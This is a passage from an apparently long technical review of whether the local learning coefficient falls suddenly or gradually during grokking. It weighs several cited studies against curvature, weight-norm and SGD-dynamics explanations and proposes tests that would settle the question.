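Grokking happens within one network, so the most direct evidence is a curve of λ̂ at successive checkpoints of a training run. Several such curves exist for small networks learning modular addition. In all of them λ̂ falls around the time the network generalises, but it is harder to tell whether the fall is a single step or gradual.

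### A step or a slope

If the network switches between two regions with different learning coefficients, λ̂ should stay near the memorising value while test accuracy is low, fall over a period that is short relative to this plateau, and then stay near the generalising value. If the network instead simplifies gradually, λ̂ should decline slowly, possibly starting before test accuracy rises and continuing after accuracy reaches its maximum.

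In Nanda and colleagues' main transformer, memorisation lasted until epoch 1,400, and test loss dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. If the network switched from one solution to another, λ̂ would stay level for about 8,000 epochs and then fall within at most 4,600. If the network simplified gradually, λ̂ would fall from around epoch 1,400, while the Fourier mechanism grew. No one seems to have published λ̂ measurements for this network.

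The fall in λ̂ need not coincide with the rise in accuracy. For a time, the network contains both the stored answers and the Fourier mechanism. If either could fit the training examples alone, the weights lie where two sets of good solutions cross, as in the example of w₁²w₂². At such a crossing, λ is no higher than the lower of the two separate values. So λ could fall as soon as the Fourier mechanism can fit the training set alone, even if the stored answers still make the predictions on other sums wrong.

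### Curves that follow test loss

The hackathon team that measured how λ̂ grows with p also tracked λ̂ during training. They took 25 checkpoints of a network learning addition modulo 53, one every 60 batches of 64 examples. Because the network had not settled at a minimum, they restricted the sampler to directions orthogonal to the gradient. The sampler used only training data, yet λ̂ closely followed the loss on held-out sums. λ̂ fell while held-out loss was falling and training loss had already levelled off. A second network, with its own sampling run, gave a similar curve.

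The team adjusted the sampler's temperature and search directions and kept the version that gave the best results. If "best" meant closest to the held-out loss, the match is partly a result of that choice. The curve also has few points for judging how fast the coefficient changes. The network processed 3,840 examples between two checkpoints, more than the whole table of 2,809 sums, so a drop that fell between them would look the same whether it took 5 batches or 60.

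λ̂ computed on the training data again closely tracked test loss in a later run that used devinterp, a Python package for estimating λ. This makes it less likely that the first result came from one team's code or from the restriction on the search directions.

If λ̂ tracks test loss, it changes about as fast as test loss does, and in grokking that change can still take thousands of epochs. The match is also weak evidence about λ in particular, because a small network on this task goes through one major change and many quantities change with it. One of them is the weight norm, which gave a very similar curve when someone repeated the devinterp run.

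### Before and after in 168 networks

Lakkapragada trained a much larger set of 500 networks, again on addition modulo 53, with 40% of the table as training data. Of these, 168 grokked. For each network that grokked, Lakkapragada measured λ̂, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), once when the network had only memorised and once after it had generalised, and plotted the differences as "LLC jumps".

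Here "jump" means only the difference between two estimates, the first from a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, and the second from one with perfect accuracy on both. The whole delay can lie between them, and a sudden drop would give the same histogram as a steady decline. Lakkapragada recorded loss and accuracy, but not λ̂, at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints in every run.

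Lakkapragada's analysis leaves out the other 332 networks, which could have served as a control. If λ̂ also fell in networks that kept training without generalising, the fall would have less to do with grokking.

*Less is More* (2025), a study of language models' internal representations, includes this control for a different measure in an experiment on addition modulo p. It tracks local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations of similar inputs vary. In networks that grokked, the average dimension on the training data rose at first and later dropped significantly. In two runs that trained on 10% and 15% of the table and did not generalise in the time allowed, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. This is good evidence that the drop in dimension accompanies generalisation and not just long training. The result can't replace the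 missing control on λ̂, because the dimension describes the network's activity, while λ describes the loss around its weights.

### The average over 100 seeds

Cullen and colleagues made the largest set of λ̂ curves. They trained their quadratic network, which has 1,024 hidden neurons, on 40% of the table at p = 53 and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Their standard run lasts 100,000 epochs with a checkpoint every 100, which gives about 1,000 values of λ̂ per run, so sparse checkpoints are not a problem here.

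Training loss fell sharply and training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. During the long delay that followed, the average λ̂ rose to a peak before validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out sums) rose sharply. After the peak, λ̂ declined, and it kept falling after accuracy had levelled off until it reached a plateau. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex memorising region to a simpler generalising one, followed by further simplification under weight decay.

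Cullen and colleagues describe a peak in the learning coefficient before it drops, whereas a single switch would produce a plateau at the memorising value. A single switch would also be complete once the network generalised, but the measured coefficient continues to change after that.

The early rise may partly reflect the estimator's downward bias, which shrinks as training loss approaches its minimum. The learning coefficient itself may also rise, since a network trained with squared error can classify every training example correctly long before its outputs match their targets.

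The late decline in λ̂ is harder to explain by a single switch between solutions. If each solution has one value of λ and the network moves between them once, λ̂ should level off when validation accuracy does. Averaging over seeds does not explain the decline either, because once average accuracy has reached its maximum, every run has generalised and any drop tied to the rise in accuracy has already happened.

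Even with the late decline, a switch could still account for part of the fall. The network could jump to a generalising solution and then simplify within that region, as weight decay might turn off surplus neurons one at a time. By the formulas for this network, turning off one neuron lowers λ by 52.5 at p = 53, and a long series of such steps would look smooth. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it reaches 100% as soon as the right answer scores highest on every sum, while the validation loss can keep improving. Cullen and colleagues find that λ̂ closely mirrors this loss. They don't state how much of the total decline comes after accuracy levels off, and that share would limit how large a single drop could be.

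Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays, and report that λ̂ tracks generalisation in these runs too. At higher learning rates, λ̂ peaked lower and grokking was less severe. They measure severity as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run, and set it to zero for networks that end below 95% validation accuracy. A network that memorised at once and generalised completely after 40% of the run would score about 0.4.

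They suggest that a high learning rate steers the network away from complex regions, but stress that this is an interpretation. The lower severity score can be explained without it, because a higher learning rate could close the gap earlier just by moving the network faster along the same path. The lower peak in λ̂ is more informative, since speed alone would not change its height.

### The comparison with curvature

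Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures over all directions. They estimated it with Hutchinson's method, which computes v·Hv for random vectors v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The terms that mix different weights average to zero, so the mean of v·Hv over many vectors approximates the trace. This avoids storing H, which would have 162,816 rows for this network. They used 100 vectors per estimate.

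The trace and λ̂ moved together until the end of the grokking phase. Both peaked before validation accuracy rose, and then fell. After accuracy levelled off, λ̂ kept falling but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues take this to mean that the network was still becoming simpler while the loss grew steeper in the directions that remained in use. They conclude that curvature is a useful proxy for complexity during the transition but an incomplete measure of it.

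Given the early agreement, λ̂ adds little to an ordinary measure of flatness for detecting grokking in this network. The sampler's settings may explain the agreement. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, λ̂ is about three times the trace if most of the curvature lies in directions whose curvature is well below 1/6.

The later divergence does not prove that λ fell. The table shows an invented quadratic loss with 100 directions, first with equal curvatures and then with a few steep directions and many flat ones. The λ̂ values come from the earlier formula for a quadratic loss, with the same settings, and assume that the sampler runs long enough to settle.

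| Curvatures | Hessian trace | λ̂ | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 directions at 0.1 | 10 | 18.8 | 50 |
| 10 directions at 2 and 90 at 0.01 | 20.9 | 7.2 | 50 |

The trace doubles and λ̂ falls by more than half, but λ is the same in both rows. The divergence in the trained networks could have the same cause. It shows that, after the network had generalised, the curvature was shifting towards fewer directions, λ was falling, or both. Repeating the estimates with a higher nβ or a weaker spring would help to distinguish these explanations. In the invented example, either change would move λ̂ towards 50 at both times.

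The Hessian trace has its own weakness at checkpoints that are not minima, where upward and downward curvature can cancel. Cullen and colleagues give the example of x² − y², whose trace is zero although the surface is not flat.

### A single run with two measures

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports λ̂ at 100 checkpoints of a network trained on addition modulo 53. λ̂ rose at first and then decayed smoothly for the rest of training. The curve comes from a single seed, so averaging across seeds cannot have smoothed it.

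At the same checkpoints, they counted the network's effective features. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for this purpose, expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a larger learned set. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is exp(−Σ p_i·log p_i). Fifty equally used features count as 50, and rarely active features add little. This number dropped sharply when the network generalised, around epoch 60.

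Both measures come from the same run. The checkpoints were close enough together to show a sharp change in the features, so the spacing of the checkpoints can't explain why λ̂ looks smooth. This is the best published evidence that λ̂ declines gradually within one network, but it comes from a single run, and Bereska and colleagues describe their results on training dynamics as preliminary and exploratory.

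They also report a correlation of 0.908 between the two curves. The correlation is high mostly because both curves are high early in training and low later, so it doesn't show that they fall at the same time or speed. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is overstated if the test treats successive checkpoints of one network as independent.

### Transformers

No one seems to have published a λ̂ curve for a transformer that groks modular arithmetic. *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, but its graph of a learning coefficient collapsing as accuracy rises is for a different model.

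That model, which they call the Singular Feature Machine, is a table of p × p weights, one for each pairing of a frequency in the first number with a frequency in the second. Its "λ" is half the number of non-zero weights. A table that memorises uses every weight, which gives a "λ" of p²/2, or about 4,700 for p = 97. Addition needs only the weights that pair equal frequencies, which gives p/2, or 48.5. After each update, a rule sets to zero every weight smaller than √(2β·log n/n), where β is here the strength of a penalty on non-zero weights. The collapse therefore results from the rule, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They present the model as a source of hypotheses about transformers.

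Their explanation of the collapse has a further problem. They say the threshold rises as data accumulate, but log n/n falls once n is above 2.7. With β = 1, the threshold is 0.30 at n = 100 and 0.04 at n = 10,000, so more data would prune fewer weights unless β rose as well.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how compressible the transformer's weights are. They rounded each weight to one of four levels, cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, and estimated the length of the shortest program that would produce each distinct block. They then summed these lengths, adding a small amount for repeated blocks. The total fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalise. It stayed high in a network trained on random labels, and shuffling the trained weights brought it back almost to its starting level. A two-layer transformer showed the same pattern. This is reasonable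 evidence that the weights become more regular during grokking. Whether the fall is abrupt depends on the time scale, because those 9,000 steps are 9% of the 100,000-step run but nine times as long as all the training before them. Zhang and colleagues say that they use "phase transition" for transformers only to describe abrupt changes in their measurements, and don't claim a first-order transition.

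The measured λ̂ curves for transformers come from other tasks. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ̂ throughout training for transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. In the version where every sequence has a new task, λ̂ increased over the first two stages of training, in which the network learned to predict roughly zero for everything and then began to use the examples. In the third and fourth stages, λ̂ decreased and parts of the network concentrated their computation on fewer dimensions. Earlier, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used changes in λ̂ to mark the boundaries of such stages.

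Every sequence contained a new task, so the network had no fixed list of tasks to memorise. This shows that λ̂ can fall without starting from a memorising solution, which makes it more plausible that the late decline in Cullen and colleagues' networks is simplification within the generalising solution.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the evidence from λ̂ as largely retrospective. Researchers find a change in the curve after training and match it to an event they already know about, and no one has yet shown that λ̂ can predict a transition. The early peak in Cullen and colleagues' curve might serve as a warning of grokking, but a peak can be recognised only once λ̂ has started to fall. Researchers would also have to show that λ̂ does not peak in networks that never generalise.

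### Why a jump could look gradual

Averaging λ̂ over seeds can turn sudden drops into a slow decline, because networks grok at different times. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports ten seeds of a 12,000-parameter network. In each run, held-out accuracy stayed near chance and then rose sharply, somewhere between about epochs 320 and 760. If λ̂ fell within 20 epochs in every run, and the drops were spread evenly over that range, the average would decline for about 460 epochs.

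The timing of grokking can depend mostly on the optimisation seed. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 30 networks trained on versions of addition modulo 97 with the numbers and answers relabelled at random. All 30 generalised, and the optimisation seed accounted for about 93% of the variance in the midpoint of the transition. The slope of a curve averaged over networks is therefore a poor guide to how fast λ̂ falls in any one of them.

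The estimator may also make a real jump look gradual. Near the boundary between two regions, a sampler that starts on the memorising side can cross into the generalising one, and its average then mixes the two. λ̂ would start to fall before the network had moved. In the middle of the transition, the checkpoint may not be near a minimum, in which case there is no well-defined λ for λ̂ to approach. Both problems affect the checkpoints that matter most for deciding whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

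The method can in principle detect sudden changes. In Chen and colleagues' toy autoencoder, λ̂ jumped when the loss dropped. Lau and colleagues suggest using λ̂ to study whether networks generally learn this way, staying near one saddle point of the loss for a while before moving to the next. But the autoencoder has 18 weights, and its loss changes visibly at each transition, whereas in grokking the training loss is close to zero both before and after the transition.

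### Tests that would decide

The simplest test is to measure, for each seed, how long λ̂ takes to cover, say, the middle 80% of its total fall, and divide this by the length of the delay before generalisation. A small ratio in most runs would support a switch. Aligning the curves at the point where each network reaches 50% validation accuracy before averaging them would remove most of the smearing. The experimenter should fix the rule for locating the fall beforehand, because when Lakkapragada looked for transitions in the toy autoencoder, the results varied greatly with the detection method.

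Bereska and colleagues' run is a single case of this test, and it favours a gradual decline. Cullen and colleagues also appear to show single runs in their additional plots, since their baseline uses one fixed seed. They discuss only how well λ̂ tracks generalisation, not how long λ̂ takes to fall.

A second test is to measure λ̂ across many seeds at one training step, chosen so that about half the networks have generalised. A histogram of these values should have two peaks with little between them if λ̂ switches between two values, but many intermediate values if it declines gradually. Lakkapragada's histogram can't be used for this test because it shows the size of the change in λ̂ for each network, not the values at a common step.

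A rough version of the test is possible without the individual values, using only the average and standard deviation across seeds. If every network is at either a high value H or a low value L, and the average is M, the variance is (M − L)(H − M). Halfway through the decline, the standard deviation would be half the total drop. This is the largest spread possible for values between L and H, and any networks at intermediate values would reduce it. Cullen and colleagues plot a band of one standard deviation around their average but don't discuss its width. Sampling noise and differences between the seeds' starting and final levels would widen the band, so a narrow band would be more conclusive than a wide one.

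The third test varies the size of the problem. First-order transitions usually become sharper in larger systems, so the fall in λ̂ should take up a smaller share of the delay as p or the width grows. The range needn't be large, because Zhang and colleagues found that the time to grok grew roughly as p^2.2 for primes from 29 to 113, or about twentyfold. If the fall in λ̂ lengthened much less than that, its share of the delay would clearly shrink. Cullen and colleagues have curves for several values of p and several widths, but have not compared the length of the fall across them.

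No one seems to have reported the second or third test. Both might be possible without new training runs, because Cullen and colleagues' code repository has a file of losses, accuracies and λ̂ values for each run.

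## From sample size to training time

Watanabe's theorem describes a posterior that changes as new examples arrive. During grokking, the network takes more steps on the same training set, so the posterior stays the same. If the posterior explains grokking, the network must begin in a region with little posterior mass and later move to one with more.

The free energies can at most determine where the network ends up. The training process determines how long it takes to get there. Even if the training set is larger than the critical sample size, the delay could therefore be a hundred steps or a million.

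### SGD as a sampler

The usual argument for treating a trained network as a sample from a posterior comes from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017), which studies SGD with a constant learning rate. Near a minimum, each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep moving. The distribution of the weights eventually stops changing, and this stationary distribution can resemble a posterior.

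A single weight w with loss ½Aw² shows how. Let η be the learning rate, S the number of examples in a batch, and C the variance of the gradient from one example to another. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηA, which shrinks its variance by a factor of about 1 − 2ηA, while the gradient noise adds η²C/S. These effects balance when the variance of w is ηC/(2SA). A posterior proportional to exp(−nβ·½Aw²) has variance 1/(nβA), so the two distributions match if

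nβ = 2S/(ηC).

With batches of 100 examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and C = 1, nβ is 20,000. The resulting posterior is tempered, meaning β need not be 1.

The number of training steps does not appear in this formula, so training for longer does not act like adding data. The size of the training set does not appear either. Giving the loss more weight, as extra data would in a Bayesian posterior, would require a lower learning rate or larger batches.

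Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is normally distributed, that its covariance is the same throughout the region the weights explore, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction.

The assumption about curvature excludes singular models. A minimum with positive curvature in all d directions has λ = d/2, so under this assumption all minima of the same network would have the same λ. Along a flat direction the loss exerts no restoring force on the weights, so without weight decay they have no stationary distribution there.

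Constant noise is also a poor assumption for a network that has memorised its training set. If the network fits every example exactly, the gradient for each example is zero, so C is zero too, and no noise remains to carry the network towards the generalising region. Batch noise also vanishes when every step uses the whole training set. The networks in the repeat of the devinterp run, where weight norm gave nearly the same curve as λ̂, were trained this way and still grokked. So grokking does not require the noise on which the comparison with a posterior depends.

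With more than one weight, the relative strength of the noise in different directions also matters. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the stationary distribution is a tempered posterior. If its covariance is proportional to the curvature, the weights spread equally far in steep and shallow directions, whereas a posterior spreads further in shallow ones. For a loss based on log probabilities, the noise has this covariance when the model's predicted probabilities are correct.

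Finally, the result applies to a network that has reached equilibrium around one minimum. Mandt and colleagues note that their assumptions often fail while SGD is still searching for an optimum. A network that has memorised its training data and is about to grok may look settled because its training loss is low, but it has not reached equilibrium over the whole weight space. The distribution around one minimum doesn't determine how much of training is spent near each of two minima.

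### Drift towards lower λ on a fixed training set

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, comes closer to what happens in grokking by keeping the training set fixed and studying how weights with zero training loss move under small random noise. The model covers SGLD, and SGD if its noise is equally strong in every direction. As the learning rate goes to zero, the weights stay close to the zero-loss set but can still travel along it. Larsson finds that they move towards the parts with lower λ.

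The loss w₁⁴w₂², a variant of the crossing lines, shows why. It is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the loss grows as w₂² when the weights move off the w₁-axis, so λ = 1/2 on that axis, and as w₁⁴ when they move off the w₂-axis, so λ = 1/4 there.

Suppose the weights start on the w₁-axis at w₁ = 1. Noise pushes w₂ slightly away from zero in both directions, which makes the loss slightly positive. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is four times the loss divided by w₁, so gradient descent pushes w₁ towards zero. In Larsson's limit the average push is 2/w₁, which grows without bound as w₁ approaches zero. Once the weights reach the w₂-axis, they stay on it and keep moving. The training loss is close to zero throughout, and the weights cross no barrier.

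The limiting equation also gives the mean time to reach the crossing from w₁ = 1, which is 1/(2η²) steps if each component of the gradient has noise of variance 2. That is 5,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 for 0.001. The number of steps needed to fit the training data grows only in proportion to 1/η. A small learning rate therefore produces a quick fit followed by a long drift at near-zero training loss, which resembles the delay in grokking.

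The result is still far from an explanation of grokking. Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but doesn't prove that the process converges to it. The mathematics requires equal noise in all directions and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. The drift can also reach only solutions connected to the starting point by a continuous path of zero-loss weights, and it is unclear whether such a path joins the memorising and generalising solutions for modular addition. Weight decay is less of a problem, since it only adds a pull towards smaller weights along the zero-loss set.

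In this result, λ is defined by the training loss on one fixed sample, while Watanabe's theorem uses the population loss and applies as the sample size grows. Larsson describes a rigorous connection between the two as an open problem.

### How Cullen and colleagues changed their claim

Cullen and colleagues changed their position on this question during 2026. In the March version of their paper, titled *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (a basin is a region of weight space around a set of low-loss solutions), they said that once training loss is low, stochastic optimisation implicitly favours regions with lower λ, and that the move to these regions coincides with the start of generalisation. They cited Mandt and colleagues in support, but acknowledged that a complete connection between the posterior and SGD was missing.

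In the revised version, λ ranks the basins and optimisation determines when the network moves between them. Cullen and colleagues now decline to equate sample size with training time, and they have replaced "phase transition" with "basin selection" in the title. But they still refer to a phase transition in the conclusion, and they still write in an appendix heading that λ "explains" the effect of the learning rate, although they call the connection interpretive in the text below it.

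The revised claim is easier to defend because it predicts less. If λ only ranks the basins, the theory is compatible with a delay of any length, and with a network that never generalises in the time available. To test the claim, researchers have to check whether the generalising basin has the lower λ and whether networks usually end up there. A good match between λ̂ and test loss during training is not enough.

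### The exponential-rate hypothesis

Lakkapragada tried to recover a prediction about timing from the free energy. The idea comes from Arrhenius's law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy needed to start it. Let i be a training step at which the network has only memorised and j a later step at which it has generalised. The hypothesis is

j − i ∝ exp(β_eff·ΔF), with ΔF = F_i − F_j,

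where F_i and F_j are the free energies at those steps and β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

Lakkapragada tested this on the 168 networks that grokked addition modulo 53. A line fitted to the logarithm of the delay against ΔF had a negative slope and a low R², meaning that it accounted for little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis.

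However, the signs in the paper conflict. If grokking lowers the free energy, F_i − F_j is positive, but Lakkapragada states that ΔF is negative. With a positive β_eff, the formula as written also implies that the logarithm of the delay rises with ΔF, but the slope is negative.

The result could still agree with the text's explanation that the delay grows exponentially with the size of the drop in free energy, but only if the plot shows F_j − F_i, so that larger drops lie further to the left. If it shows F_i − F_j, as defined, larger drops went with shorter delays, contradicting the explanation. The result is unclear until someone checks which difference the plot uses.

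The data also provide a weak test. The fit excludes the 332 networks that did not grok, and some of them may have had the longest delays, so excluding them could hide much of the trend. The free energies also depend on λ̂. With 1,123 training examples, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in λ̂ changes the free energy by 70. Such errors, if random, flatten a fitted line and lower its R².

Lakkapragada then trained 60 toy autoencoders for 4,500 iterations each. A transition was defined as any stretch in which the smoothed training loss fell by at least 10% of its total decline. This time the fitted slope was positive, as the formula predicts, but a cruder method of detecting transitions gave a negative slope. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects came partly from the detection method. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

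### Why the barrier matters

Even with consistent signs and better data, the difference between the end states is the wrong quantity for an escape time. In Arrhenius's law, the time to leave a state depends on the height of the barrier that the system has to cross. If F_A is the free energy of the starting state and F_top that of the highest point on the easiest route out, then

time from A to B ∝ exp(F_top − F_A),

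with the temperature included in the free energies. For the return journey, F_B replaces F_A. Dividing one time by the other cancels F_top and leaves exp(F_B − F_A). The difference between the end states therefore sets the ratio of the two times, and with it the share of time spent in each state, but neither time on its own.

Suppose that B lies 10 below A. If the top of the barrier is 5 above A, the exponential factor in the time to leave A is e⁵, or about 148. If it is 20 above A, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, even though the drop from A to B is the same. Mandt and colleagues similarly note that SGD noise may take so long to carry the weights over a high barrier that a local minimum is very stable.

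The end states could still predict the delay if lower end states happened to have lower barriers. Chemists find this pattern in some families of similar reactions, but it would make delays shorter for larger drops, not longer. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free-energy barriers as future work, and no one can test the hypothesis directly without one.

There may be no barrier to measure. In Larsson's model the weights drift to a lower λ at near-zero loss, and full-batch training has no batch noise to push a network over one. Varying the learning rate could distinguish these mechanisms, because each implies a different relation between learning rate and delay.

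| What causes the delay | Delay in steps | Effect of halving the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, steady descent, including shrinkage by weight decay | proportional to 1/η | doubles the delay |
| Noise-driven drift along zero-loss weights | proportional to 1/η² | quadruples the delay |
| Noise-driven escape over a barrier | mainly exp(constant/η) | squares the exponential factor |

The last row follows from the formula nβ = 2S/(ηC), which puts the learning rate in the exponent. An exponential factor of 148 would become about 22,000. All three rows assume a small learning rate and no other changes to the training.

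Cullen and colleagues varied the learning rate at several strengths of weight decay. In the first version of their paper, they described the severity of grokking as decaying exponentially with the learning rate. This doesn't settle which row applies, because their severity score is not a delay in steps, and all three relations could look like exponential decay over a limited range. On a log-log plot of delay against learning rate, the slope would be −1 for steady descent and −2 for drift.

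The lower peak in λ̂ reported at higher learning rates could come partly from the estimator. At a higher learning rate, the weights fluctuate at a higher average loss above the minimum. In the one-weight example, this excess loss averages ηC/(4S), which is proportional to η. A checkpoint above the minimum gives a λ̂ that is too low. One could check for this effect by training each checkpoint briefly at a very low learning rate before estimating λ.

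### Weight norm as a rival explanation

If steady descent accounts for the delay, weight decay is the obvious driving force. In an online discussion of the devinterp curve, one participant argued that a simple explanation based on regularisation seems enough to account for the training dynamics, so a more elaborate one based on singular learning theory isn't obviously needed. They added that they had not thought about it enough. The person who had repeated the run concluded that λ̂ and weight norm measure basically the same thing in this set-up.

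*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) expresses the regularisation explanation as a formula. It predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after grokking. The experiment used p = 97, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each weight decay strength. The adjusted delay in the table is the delay multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio, which should be constant if the formula is right.

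| Weight decay | Networks that grokked | Mean step at which they grokked | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, the time to grok fell sixfold, but the adjusted delay fell by only about a third. The size of the adjusted delay is also consistent with weight decay alone shrinking the weights, which would give 1/(2η), or 500 steps, if the recorded norm is the squared one. This is good evidence that shrinkage by weight decay sets much of the delay in this range, and explaining that part doesn't require noise or λ.

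The formula is less useful for prediction because it requires the norm after grokking. It also fails at a weight decay of 2.0, where the recorded norm was about the same after memorisation (599) and at the end (602). The formula therefore gives no delay, but three networks grokked very late.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, holding the norm at a chosen value during training. The networks grokked at every value tested, and the time to grok grew exponentially with the norm before levelling off at high norms. When the norm was free to change, the value at which a network grokked depended on weight decay but varied by only about 3% across learning rates, while the time to grok varied about fourfold. This is what we would expect if the networks followed a similar path at different speeds.

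These results are evidence that the norm strongly influences when a network groks, but they also show that the norm doesn't have to fall. Explicit regularisation can't be the whole explanation either, since Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay. The effect of the norm on speed is also less general than the title suggests. In an attention model and on sparse parity (where the answer depends on a few bits of the input), the networks still grokked near a norm set by weight decay, but the long delays at high norms did not all recur.

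A commenter in the online discussion defended λ̂ as a quantity separate from the weight norm, since no general reason is known for λ and the norm to be related. In the free energy formula, λ multiplies log n, while the norm affects only the constant-order term, through the prior. In the linear-regression transformer of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, λ̂ falls during later stages of training while the norm rises. The commenter guessed that in grokking the simpler solution just happens to have the smaller norm.

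The transformer is a good counterexample to the idea that λ̂ and norm always measure the same thing. The argument about constant order is weaker because it assumes a fixed prior. Grokking experiments usually fix the strength of weight decay, δ, which adds (δ/2)·|w|² to the average loss. In a posterior built from that loss, the term becomes n·(δ/2)·|w|², which grows linearly in n, faster than λ·log n. With δ = 0.01, 3,830 examples and squared norms that differ by 1,000, it contributes 19,150 to the difference in free energy, while a difference of 100 in λ contributes 825. Norm may therefore be more than a minor correction, although the calculation is only approximate for the many experiments that use AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

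The clamped networks would allow a cleaner comparison because their norm can't change. If λ̂ still fell as they generalised, it would be measuring something other than the norm. No one seems to have published λ̂ for such runs.

### Changing λ to change the algorithm

All the evidence on λ̂ so far comes from observing it during or after training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead changed the training data to alter the λ of particular solutions, then looked at which solution new networks learned.

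Their transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. For example, (()()) is correctly nested and )( is not. The training data contained no sequences like )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in a wrong order. Two rules therefore fit every training example: Equal-Count, which accepts any sequence with equal numbers of each, and Nested, which accepts only correctly nested sequences. Accuracy on the sequences missing from training shows which rule a network has learned, because it is close to 0 for Equal-Count and close to 1 for Nested.

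Both rules can reach zero training loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. To change the balance, Wang and Murfet measured each training example's susceptibility, which is how much the example affects the λ̂ of each solution. They sampled weights around a trained network and calculated the negative of the covariance between the overall excess loss and the loss on that example. This let them estimate, without retraining, how λ̂ would respond to a slightly greater weight on the example. They then looked for examples with very different susceptibilities for the two rules.

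Wang and Murfet found two types of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and should raise λ for Nested. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra parentheses of one kind, and more closing than opening parentheses for most of their length. They should raise λ for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet made two new training sets by adding generated examples of each type, measured λ̂ for 15 existing networks on each set, and trained 100 new networks on every version of the data.

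| Training data | Change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With almost-nested sequences | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With almost-equal sequences | fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The almost-nested data worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal data lowered λ̂ for Nested instead of raising it for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for their linear approximation. Still, the change in λ̂ favoured Nested, and the networks also shifted towards it.

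This is the strongest evidence that λ̂ is useful in practice for predicting which of two equally good solutions training will reach. It doesn't establish that λ causes this outcome, because the added examples may also teach one of the rules directly. A network can reject an almost-nested sequence by counting, which is the Equal-Count rule. It can reject many almost-equal sequences by detecting an unmatched closing parenthesis, which is part of the Nested rule. Examples that favour one rule in this way, but have equal susceptibilities for both, would help separate the two explanations.

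The trained networks also don't look like samples from a posterior. On the original data, some networks learned one rule and some the other, depending on the random seed. If the two values of λ differed by 5, a posterior with 10,000 examples would favour the lower one by 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, to 1. So unless the two values are almost equal, the mixture must come from the training process. Wang and Murfet say the link between SGD and the posterior remains a hypothesis, and they count their results as further evidence for it.

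The experiment doesn't settle the question of timing for grokking, because it compares the final states of separate networks, none of which had to leave one solution for another. Also, neither rule is a memorising solution, and both are right on every new sequence of the kind used in training. In another experiment, Wang and Murfet changed the timing of a transition. They gave more weight to repeated word patterns in the training text of a small language model, and the attention heads that continue such patterns formed earlier. But under almost any theory, we would expect more weight on the relevant examples to speed up learning.

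A version for modular addition would keep the number of training sums fixed and choose them to raise λ̂ for the memorising solution but not for the generalising one. If λ affects the timing, networks trained on these sums should generalise sooner than networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen sums. The experimenter would also have to match the two groups' weight norms after memorisation, since sums that are harder to memorise probably need larger weights.
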